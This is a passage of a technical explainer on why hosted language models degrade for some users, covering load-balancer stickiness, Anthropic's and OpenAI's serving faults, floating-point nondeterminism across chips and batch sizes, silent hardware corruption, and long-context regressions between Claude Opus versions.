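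Anthropic said only that follow-up requests were "likely" to return to the same server, which suggests something between these rows. Suppose a follow-up stays on its server with probability s, and otherwise the load balancer chooses afresh. To escape the fault, a user's first request must reach a sound server, which has probability 1 − p, and each later request must stay there or move to another sound server, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)p. The share of users who meet the fault is therefore

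1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − s)p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting s to 0 gives the formula for independent choices, and setting it to 1 gives p. With s = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, 4.6% of users hit the fault and get an average of about 8.7 bad replies each.

These formulas suggest that Anthropic's 30% is lower than independent routing would have produced. Since each message can set off many requests, a regular user could easily make 500 in a month. If each request had been routed independently, even a 0.8% error rate would have sent at least one request from 98% of such users to the wrong servers, and the rate was much higher after August 29. Stickiness probably explains part of the gap, but some of it must come from people who tried Claude Code only briefly or used other models. Anthropic's figures don't allow these effects to be separated.

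Stickiness also affects what users can do about a fault. If the load balancer picks a server per session, a user who opens a new conversation has a 99.2% chance of avoiding the faulty server, while one who keeps retrying in the old conversation will probably reach it each time. But a new conversation might go back to the same server if it begins with the same text as the old one. OpenAI's router chooses a machine partly from a fingerprint of about the first 256 tokens, according to the company's caching guide, and a coding assistant usually begins every conversation with the same instructions.

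### Which figures a provider should report

The share of requests that are misrouted doesn't depend on how the load balancer groups them. A rate of 0.8% could therefore mean that a third of users occasionally get a bad response, or that one user in 125 gets only bad responses.

The share of users with at least one bad reply, by contrast, can look alarming even when the harm is slight. If each request is routed independently and p = 0.8%, about four fifths of the affected users who send 50 requests get exactly one bad reply, which most of them probably put down to chance. The share also grows with the number of requests, from 3.9% of users after 5 requests to 33% after 50 and 98% after 500. A provider could therefore make the same fault look small or large by counting over a day or over a month.

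A useful report would give the shares of requests and of users affected, for the same product and dates, and say how many bad replies those users got. The median and the share of users who got more than, say, five would be enough. It would also give the share of requests affected over the whole period as well as at the peak, because the peak-hour share is a poor guide to the total. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account, but on how the errors were spread among users it said only that some were affected more severely. Its figures don't show whether the typical affected Claude Code user had one bad message or fifty.

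Providers can count how many requests each user sent to a faulty server if they record the user and the server for every request, as the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied does. Engineers also need these counts because fifty bad replies to one person are weaker evidence of a widespread fault than one bad reply to each of fifty people.

### Routing between models

A load balancer normally chooses between servers that run the same model, but some products also choose between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* says the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such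 as users switching models by hand. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller "mini" versions of both models.

In a post on August 8, which Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this system's "autoswitcher" had broken the day before, when GPT-5 launched, and been out for "a chunk of the day", and "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". He promised to change when the router switches models, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that he also answered complaints in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. OpenAI's statement gave no figure for how many requests or users the fault affected.

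Altman's description suggests that questions meant for the reasoning model went to the fast one. If so, the regression affected only hard questions, because easy ones would have gone to the fast model anyway. Developers who used OpenAI's API were probably unaffected, since they could name the reasoning model directly. Both models worked as before, so a benchmark of either would have found nothing wrong. The fault would also have been hard to see in traffic records, because the best record of which questions needed the reasoning model was probably the faulty router's own decisions.

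The launch provoked a backlash, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), which also suggested that routers might be the future of AI. Users were still complaining about routing a year later. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user posted data from a request made on August 23, 2026. The app had requested GPT-5.6 in its reasoning mode, but OpenAI's servers had passed the request to GPT-5.5-mini, a smaller model, without any notice of a usage limit. A user in another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, said that the app still labelled such replies "5.6 Sol".

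These are users' own reports, and some may describe something other than a fault. One person in the first thread saw a warning about suspicious activity on their account, so OpenAI may have restricted it on purpose. Still, someone in the thread wrote that OpenAI had deployed a fix that helped some users, and one user saw normal routing return on August 26. People in the thread said some accounts got the smaller model for days at a time, as in the bottom row of the table above, where a few users get every bad reply.

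Routing a request to the wrong model is easier to detect than routing it to a badly configured server, because the request names the model the user wanted. OpenAI's servers evidently record both that name and the model that answered. A provider can count the requests where the two differ and exclude those explained by a usage limit or security rule. The rest are errors, and sorting them by account would show whether they keep affecting the same users.

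## Errors that occur only on certain chips, compilers or batch sizes

The same model can reply differently to the same request on different servers, even when each is configured correctly, because chips and compiled programs do not all do arithmetic in the same way. Most of these differences are harmless, but a few have made replies much worse, and only for requests that ran on one kind of chip or in a batch of a certain size.

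### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers round most fractions, and the number format determines how coarsely. The 32-bit format, fp32, keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one. Language models mostly run in 16-bit formats, which take half the memory. The most common, bfloat16, keeps only 7 digits after the leading one, so neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

Suppose a model scores one candidate token 20.01 and another 20.05. The second token ranks first in fp32, but in bfloat16 both scores round to 20.0 and the tokens tie. If one part of a program uses fp32 and another uses bfloat16, they can rank different tokens first.

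Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an early version of the peer-reviewed paper on nondeterminism mentioned above. The next bfloat16 value above 1 is about 1.0078. If you add the two small numbers first, you get 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If you add 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when you then add 0.0027. In fp32 the two orders give the same answer.

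A language model computes most of its internal numbers by adding up thousands of products. Small programs called kernels do this work on the chip, splitting long sums into pieces so that many cores can work at once. How a kernel splits a sum affects the order of addition, and therefore the last digits of the result. The split can vary with the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests in the batch.

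### Why batch size changes the reply

Thinking Machines found that the kernels a language model uses to write a reply almost always add numbers in a fixed order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gives the same result down to the last bit. Replies therefore almost never vary because parallel cores add their results in whatever order they finish, although this is a common explanation.

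Batch size varies with the load on the server, and it can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers. When a batch is large, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch has too few sums to keep all the cores busy, so a kernel may split each sum among several cores.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the team switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

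Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. This is probably typical, because a tiny numerical change can switch the model's choice only when two tokens are almost equally likely.

Fixing the order of addition slows the model down. A smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to process 1,000 short requests on standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source serving program, built on this work. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast kernels, checks their output from time to time against a slower reproducible calculation, and redoes any part that doesn't match.

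Other people's requests can affect a reply through routing as well as rounding. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only some of their parts. These parts have limited capacity, so which ones handle a token can depend on the other requests in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025).

AI agents now write some GPU kernels, which may make the problem more common because the usual tests check only that a kernel is fast and that its results are close enough to a reference. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published agent-written kernels for which batch size was relevant and found 19 whose results for a request depended on the rest of the batch. One used the batch size to calculate how many pieces to split a sum into. A tool that rejects such kernels during development raised the share of sound kernels from 67.6% to 91.9% and kept 91.8% of the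 gain in speed.

### Differences between GPU types

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models on three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100, L40S and H100) with identical software, always taking the most probable token. Depending on the model and benchmark, at least two of the GPU types gave different text on 31% to 100% of problems. Even on a single type of GPU, up to 25% of replies changed between runs because the batches differed.

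Results can differ between chips partly because the software picks kernels for speed. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on all three GPU types, it chose the same settings for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. The chips' matrix units also round in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that vary between generations. Repeating a prompt on one chip may not reveal these differences. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses the case where two kernels each give the same result every time, but their results differ from each other.

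It may seem odd that changes in the last digits could alter most replies. The reason is that a reply has many tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that at about 1% of positions, the top token was at most 11% more likely than the runner-up. Moving to another GPU type typically changed the ratio between the two by about 6%. Roughly 0.6% of positions are close enough for a change of that size to matter, and half of the changes go in the direction that switches the order, so about 0.3% of tokens switch. The chance that a 300-token reply contains at least one switch is then 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or 59%. (This uses the typical change for every token. A fuller calculation in the paper tended to give about 1.5 times the measured rate of divergence.)

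More precise arithmetic makes switches proportionally rarer but doesn't eliminate them. When the models ran in fp32, their results still differed between GPU types on up to 0.51% of problems.

These differences do not seem to make one chip worse than another. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across the combinations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics contest and 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. If each combination were a fresh attempt at the same questions, chance alone could produce standard deviations of up to 9 points on 30 questions and 2 points on 500. The results are therefore consistent with the combinations being equally good.

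Ordinary nondeterminism of this kind is not a regression, but it makes regressions harder to find because engineers can't treat a difference in text between two platforms as a sign that something is wrong. They can also mistake the cause of a difference. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made replies differ between GPU types on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have given identical replies.

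### Anthropic's approximate top-k fault

The fault that Anthropic found hardest to diagnose in 2025 began with a rounding problem. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the company's TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They deployed a workaround for this case.

The underlying cause was that operations which should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions. Anthropic's models compute next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32. By default, XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, can switch some operations to fp32 when that is faster.

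A token can disappear as a result. With scores of 20.01 and 20.05, for example, one step might work in fp32 and calculate the highest score as 20.05. The next step keeps only tokens that score at least that much, but it works in bfloat16, which rounds both scores to 20.0. It discards both tokens, and the model has to choose from less suitable ones. The real code was more complicated, but Anthropic says it also sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. A code change on August 11, 2025 included a short program that reproduced the problem and showed that the compiler setting caused it, though the setting was working as intended.

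Later that month, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the mismatch. Its report dates this deployment to August 25 in the summary of the fault and August 26 in the technical explanation. The 26th seems more likely, because the report's timeline lists deployments on both days and the other TPU fault, described below, dates from the 25th.

The rewrite also removed the December workaround, because the engineers believed they had fixed the problem that made it necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a different bug, in an operation called approximate top-k.

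Approximate top-k searches for the k most probable tokens without sorting the whole vocabulary. It suits TPUs, which are much faster at multiplying matrices than at comparing numbers. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the algorithm, gives the fourth-generation TPU's speed as 274 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication but only 4.3 trillion for simple steps such as comparisons. The algorithm divides the candidates into bins, keeps the best one from each bin and, if necessary, sorts those it kept.

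A high-ranking token is lost only if it shares a bin with a better one. If you divided a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at random into 782 bins of 128, an average of 39 of the true top 40 would survive. The default target in JAX, the software library that provides the operation, is to keep 95% of the top k. The most probable token is always kept, so the design can lose only lower-ranked tokens, which the model would rarely choose. That was a reasonable tradeoff for the extra speed.

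For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled code sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. Batch size may have mattered because compilers often generate different instructions for arrays of different sizes, though Anthropic does not explain this. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a test that ran there would have passed. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the affected code, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

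Losing the most probable token can badly damage a reply. If a model is writing a program and the next token should be a closing bracket, with a probability of 97%, losing that token means the model samples from the other 3%. Anthropic did not publish how often this happened. If it happened at one token in a thousand, 39% of 500-token replies would contain at least one such error (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

Anthropic confirmed the bug only in Claude Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the bug, and rolled back the change there on September 12. It suspected that the bug might also have affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but could not reproduce it despite extensive investigation. It rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, but did not say when. The cloud platforms that resell Claude did not have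 the bug.

While investigating, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it once was, so they permanently switched to it and moved some further operations to fp32. They also began working with the XLA team on the compiler bug. Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency and warned that the fix might slightly change which unlikely tokens the model considers.

### Thai and Chinese characters in English replies

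The other, unrelated TPU fault began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in their context. Some people who asked a question in English got a reply with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some who asked for code got obvious syntax errors.

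The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back. It did not affect requests made through other companies' platforms. The table describes both TPU faults.

| Fault | Model | Evidence | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5 | Confirmed | Rolled back September 4 |
| Approximate top-k | Opus 3 | User reports that fitted the bug | Rolled back September 12 |
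| Approximate top-k | Sonnet 4 | Suspected, never reproduced | Rolled back, no date given |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | Confirmed | August 28 |
| Output corruption | Sonnet 4 | Confirmed | September 2 |

The routing error also affected Sonnet 4 at that time. A Sonnet 4 user who complained on August 30 might have been affected by a misrouted request, a corrupted reply or possibly a dropped token, and the complaint alone probably wouldn't have shown which.

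One of the two TPU faults inserted wrong tokens, and the other removed the right one. A program can easily detect characters from an unexpected writing system, and Anthropic has added such a check to its deployment process. But the check can't detect a syntax error, or the plausible but worse word that a dropped token would usually produce.

### OpenAI's incident of February 2024

An earlier fault at OpenAI was much easier to see because it made ChatGPT's responses nonsensical. *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an incident report on OpenAI's status site, attributes the fault to an optimisation of February 20, 2024 that introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses its next token. The program stores tokens as numbers, and it chose slightly wrong numbers because kernels produced incorrect results "when used in certain GPU configurations".

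At 11:40 pm that day, OpenAI posted that it was investigating, and at 11:47 pm it posted that it had identified the problem. It declared ChatGPT normal at 7:14 the next morning, about seven and a half hours after the first notice. Anthropic took at least nine days to roll back the approximate top-k change for the first model.

Both faults were confined to certain hardware configurations, and the difference in how quickly they were found probably has a lot to do with how visible they were. A single page of nonsense proves that something is broken, but an occasional wrong word doesn't, because working models produce those too. OpenAI did not say which GPU configurations were at fault or how many users got nonsense, so its incident can't show how little traffic needs to be affected for such an obvious fault to be noticed.

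### Chips that miscompute silently

In the cases so far, the hardware worked as designed and the software was at fault, but sometimes the chip itself is defective. Engineers usually expect a defective chip to crash, but some return wrong results without an error message. This is called silent data corruption.

Google has measured how common defective chips are in its data centres. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better. These are minimum figures, since no test finds every defect. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate of about one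 fault per thousand devices.

A large model runs on many chips at once. If one chip in a thousand is defective and a model runs on groups of 32 chips, about 3% of the groups contain at least one defective chip (1 − 0.999³²).

Most defective chips rarely produce errors. Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs and found that the median defective AI accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators in which 100 silently produced errors at that rate would have about two wrong outputs a day. Even if each one spoiled a reply, nobody would notice in a service that handles millions of requests. But a chip that fails far more often than the median could spoil many of the replies it processes. Meta warns that a persistent fault in a server that answers requests can affect thousands of users.

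The errors can also be much larger than rounding errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for over three million simulator hours. In most of the resulting errors, more than one bit was wrong. Some faults turned values into zero, infinity or an invalid number, and the errors tended to recur at regular intervals across the GPU's parallel threads rather than at random.

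Defective chips are hard to catch because their errors depend on the data, the voltage, the temperature and the age of the chip. A device may pass every test for months before it starts to fail. *SDCs in the Wild*, a ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster, found that the usual synthetic tests missed over 60% of defective devices. Many of the faults appeared only as the hardware aged. On one of Google's server platforms, Mitra and colleagues found that tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests caught another 29%, and a system that looks for suspicious events such as crashes caught 49%. Checks inside the software running on the machines caught the last 10%.

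Meta uses a similar mixture of methods. One tool tests each machine during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet. Another runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. A third looks for patterns in software errors instead of running tests, and Meta reports that it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%.

### Telling a defective chip from a software fault

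When replies are worse on some servers, engineers need to know whether to roll back a change or remove a machine. Bad changes and faulty machines tend to leave different patterns in the records.

| | Software fault | Defective chip |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | On all servers with the same chip type, compiled code and batch size | On one machine, or one group of chips that share a model |
| When it starts | With a deployment | At any time, sometimes after months of correct work |
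| What else it depends on | Batch size, model, neighbouring operations | Data, temperature, voltage, age |
| What ends it | Rolling back the change | Replacing the chip |

A fault is easiest to find when engineers group requests by whatever the fault depends on, such as the chip type or the individual machine. Comparing chip types can reveal a compiler bug, but it will hide a single bad machine, whose failures barely change the average for its type. Comparing individual machines would reveal the bad machine, as long as the provider has recorded which machine handled each request. But it makes a compiler bug harder to spot, because all the machines of one type look equally bad. Hardware differences can also matter at a level between the chip type and the individual machine, as with the older hardware that OpenAI removed from its Codex fleet.

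If a failed request fails in the same way when rerun on a second machine of the same type, the software is the likely cause. If it succeeds, engineers learn little, because a defective chip doesn't fail every time and neither did Anthropic's compiler bug. To learn more, they would have to recreate the whole batch. Comparing platforms with identical prompts has a similar limit if the prompts run in batches unlike those in real traffic.

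The pattern in the table can also mislead. Cooper and colleagues found that repeating the automatic search for the fastest kernel on the same GPU changed its choice for one of nine matrix shapes, because the leading candidates were almost equally fast. Two identical machines that tuned themselves separately could therefore run different kernels, and a bug in one kernel would look like a bad chip. Conversely, a deployment can expose an existing chip defect, and so look like the cause, if the new code uses a part of the chip that the old code rarely used.

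Mitra and colleagues write that it is daunting to quickly distinguish hardware defects from software bugs. Proving that a chip is defective can take experts several months. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, choosing those that look most worth studying. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips they were sent.

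## Regressions that appear only with long inputs

An update can make a model worse at handling long inputs without affecting its replies to short requests, because long inputs depend on parts of the system that short ones hardly use. A user who uploads a 900-page case file, which runs to roughly half a million tokens, may get worse results after the update, while a user who asks the same model on the same type of chip to check one paragraph sees no change.

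### What changes as the input grows

Many models keep track of the order of tokens with rotary position encoding, which arranges the numbers that represent a token in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster than others. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on how far apart they are. In a typical setup with 64 pairs, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full turn. If a developer trains the model on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, that pair never turns more than 53 degrees in training. In a longer text, two tokens 40,000 apart differ by 265 degrees in that pair, an angle the model did not encounter in training.

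Developers therefore slow the rotation so that long texts stay within the familiar range of angles, then train the model a little more on long texts. Newer methods slow mainly the slow pairs, because the fast ones keep track of the order of neighbouring words. Suppose the slowest pair should turn at an eighth of its original speed, but a software update drops that setting. For two tokens 500 apart, the angle becomes 3.3 degrees instead of 0.4, which probably makes little difference. For two tokens 40,000 apart, it becomes 265 degrees instead of 33. Further training can do similar damage without any bug if it consists mostly of short chats, because the model may lose some of its skill with long texts.

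Length also makes it harder for a model to pick out the text that matters. In the step called attention, the model gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token scores s points more than each of N irrelevant ones, its weight is

eˢ / (eˢ + N).

With s = 10, the relevant token gets 92% of the weight among 2,000 others but only 10% among 200,000. Suppose an update reduces the token's lead, s, from 10 to 9, perhaps because engineers stored the model's numbers with fewer digits. The token's weight falls from 92% to 80% in the short text and from 10% to 4% in the long one. The example exaggerates the problem, because real models run many attention calculations in parallel and can give relevant text a much bigger lead. But the same reduction in lead still cuts the token's weight by a larger proportion in a long text.

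The third change is in how servers save memory. For every token, a server keeps intermediate results called keys and values, which the model uses to look up information from earlier text. At the 330 kilobytes per token that Chen and colleagues calculated for Llama-3-70B, a 500,000-token conversation needs 165 gigabytes, more than two 80-gigabyte chips can hold. A server can store the results less precisely or evict (delete) those for tokens that seem unimportant. Eviction often starts only when a fixed budget runs out. If an update cuts the budget from 128,000 tokens to 64,000, a 100,000-token request loses the results for 36,000 tokens, while a 50,000-token request is unaffected. Products can also lose parts of a long history, as later sections describe for Codex, which summarises sessions, and for a fault that affected resumed Claude Code sessions.

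Long requests may run on separate servers. New code or a wrong setting on those servers affects long requests and any others the router sends there, such as the short requests that Anthropic misrouted in 2025.

The pattern of failures can help engineers tell these causes apart.

| Part of the system | Update that could harm only long inputs | Where the loss would probably appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | A lost stretch setting, or further training on short texts | Questions that connect distant passages, getting worse with distance |
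| Attention | Further training or coarser rounding that narrows the lead of relevant text | Gradually with length, and sooner if the text contains many similar passages |
| Stored keys and values | A smaller memory budget or less precise storage | Suddenly above the budget, for facts in the evicted part |
| Long-context servers | New code or settings on those servers only | Suddenly at the length where the router switches servers |

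*MSA* (2026) gives some evidence of how much attention and position encoding matter for long inputs. It describes a modified version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with attention that selects from the text and a different way of encoding positions. On a question-answering test scored by another model, the original Qwen3-4B began to degrade severely at about 128,000 tokens and scored below 1.5 by 512,000. The modified system scored 4.02 at 16,000 tokens and 3.67 at 100 million. These are the developers' own results, but if changes to these parts can make that much difference, a faulty change could presumably cause a large regression on long inputs.

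### How testers measure long-context ability

In the basic test, testers hide a fact (the "needle") in a long unrelated text (the "haystack") and ask the model for it. They repeat the question with longer texts and with the fact at different depths. Ten lengths, ten depths and five questions make 500 items, and the resulting grid shows whether failures depend on length, position or both. For example, a server that discards old results might fail only when the fact is near the beginning.

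Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI applications, argues that the needle-in-a-haystack test measures a narrow skill, finding matching words, and that good scores on it made long context look largely solved. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 made the task harder. RULER added multiple needles, chains of references to follow and words to count. HELMET used more realistic work, such as summarising long documents. NoLiMa removed the words that the question and the text had in common. For example, the text might say that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. Chroma reports that scores drop significantly on tests of this kind. AbsenceBench, which asks whether a passage is missing from a text, also gets harder as the text grows.

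Newer models also score lower as inputs get longer. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled, and beyond that their results diverged sharply. Models that reason before answering scored higher on average at every length and lost a smaller proportion of their score. In *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions about whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million.

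The decline can also be sudden. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that the F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, stayed at about 0.55 up to roughly 51,000 tokens, then fell to 0.3 within the next 13,000. (F1 combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) A test that stopped at 32,000 tokens would have missed this drop, and would also miss any update that moved it from 51,000 tokens to 40,000.

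Performance on long inputs depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier tasks, but every model's scores dropped sharply as the tasks got harder.

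### Decline with length is not a regression

None of these results shows a regression, because each compares a model with itself at different input lengths, and a regression is a drop between two versions at the same length. Suppose the old version scores 90 on short inputs and 60 on long ones, and the new version scores 95 and 62. The new version's score drops more on long inputs (33 points against 30), but it is better at both lengths. If it had scored 95 and 50 instead, it would have regressed only on long inputs, and an average over mostly short questions could still show an improvement.

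The comparison must also keep other settings the same. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured a median loss of 10.4 points in accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models. (The paper states that every model degrades, but also that one did not.) Some models also invented more answers about things not in the documents; for GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. The paper used the best temperature and hardware for each model at each length, so part of any difference could come from the settings. A provider that compared two versions this way could mistake a change of hardware for a regression, or hide a regression by choosing the hardware that suits the new version.

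A model update can change how many tokens the same text takes up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text as the previous one did. A document of 800,000 tokens under Opus 4.6 could come to 1.08 million under Opus 4.7 and no longer fit in a window of a million, while short documents would still fit. A fair comparison gives both versions the same text, even if the token counts differ.

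### Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 improved overall but got worse on a long-context test. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, gives it 157 on an index of general capability, compared with 156 for Opus 4.6. In his review *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a larger gain on another index, from 53 to 57, and a rise from 58% to 70% on a coding test by the software company Cursor.

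The loss came on MRCR, an OpenAI test. Each problem is a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, such as requests for poems about the same subject. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, for example the fourth poem, and is scored on how closely it matches the original text. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, used the hardest setting, with eight such requests. On conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 63.9%, or 70.0% by OpenAI's own measurement. On conversations of about 524,000 to a million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%.

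Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% at the shorter of these two lengths, almost 33 points below its predecessor and 20 below GPT-5.4. It also did worse at the longer length.

Mowshowitz suggests that Opus 4.6 did so well because it used a very large fixed thinking budget. Opus 4.7 doesn't support one and has only adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. But Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking at maximum effort, and it scored 93.0% on the shorter conversations and 76.0% on the longer ones, so the fixed budget can't explain the difference on its own. Opus 4.7 may think less about these problems, or it may be worse at them however long it thinks.

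Anthropic did not treat the result as a sign that long-context ability had got worse. One of its engineers wrote in a public post that the company had kept MRCR in the system card for honesty but was phasing it out. The engineer said that MRCR stacks distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long contexts, and that the company cares more about applied work with long inputs than about retrieving specific items from them. The engineer recommended GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, and said that Opus 4.7 did very well on long-context code in internal use.

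GraphWalks fills the context with a network of links between randomly named points. The model has to list either every point exactly a given number of steps from a starting point, or every point that links directly to it (its parents). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives F1 scores, out of 100, for three successive versions and for GPT-5.5.

| GraphWalks task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
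|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points a given number of steps away, 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Points a given number of steps away, about 1 million tokens | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, about 1 million tokens | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on three of the four and scored 1.8 points lower on the fourth, which may well be noise. On this evidence, it did not get worse at long inputs in general. Some users agreed, including one who told Mowshowitz's readers that long-context coding felt much improved, even at 400,000 to 500,000 tokens.

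The loss seems to affect one kind of task, picking out one of several near-identical passages. It is less clear whether it affects only long inputs, because both published MRCR results use conversations of more than 128,000 tokens. Running the same eight-request problems at 8,000 tokens would settle this: the regression would depend on length if Opus 4.7 matched Opus 4.6, and the task would be the cause if Opus 4.7 still lost 30 points.

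Anthropic's argument that MRCR is unrealistic is only partly convincing. GraphWalks, with its random names, is hardly more realistic, and some real tasks resemble MRCR. In a long coding session, the model may read the same file a dozen times as it changes and then have to work from the latest copy. A lawyer may ask for the third amendment in a file of very similar ones. The long-context section of the Opus 4.8 card reports only GraphWalks, so it doesn't show whether the newer model's MRCR score recovered.

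### Why standard suites miss these losses

Most questions in standard test sets are a few hundred tokens long, and a model can answer them without using the parts that long inputs strain. Adding one long-context test to a suite helps only a little. If MRCR were one of 50 equally weighted tests, a 33-point fall in its score would lower the average by only about 0.65 points.

A long-context score can also average results from inputs of different lengths. The Opus 4.6 system card gave a "1M" score of 38.7 on the first GraphWalks task at maximum effort. Half of the 200 problems were about 256,000 tokens long and half were about a million. The later card reports the two halves separately, as 61.1 and 16.3, which average to 38.7. An update could have raised the score on the shorter problems by 10 points and lowered it on the longer ones by 10 without changing the published score. Outsiders can't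 easily check the longer half, because those problems exceed the API's limit of a million tokens and Anthropic ran them with an internal setting.

Traffic has the same imbalance. In the Azure record mentioned earlier, only 8% of requests exceeded 8,000 tokens, and far fewer presumably reached hundreds of thousands. The longest requests probably come mostly from heavy users, because a conversation that adds 1,000 tokens a turn needs 200 turns to reach 200,000.

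Suppose a service has 10,000 users. In a week, 9,900 of them send 50 short requests each, and the other 100 run coding agents that send 1,000 requests each, 300 of them long. Long requests are 30,000 out of 595,000, or 5%. If an update doubles their failure rate from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point, but all the added failures fall on the 100 heavy users, who each get 30 more a week.

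### What a long test costs

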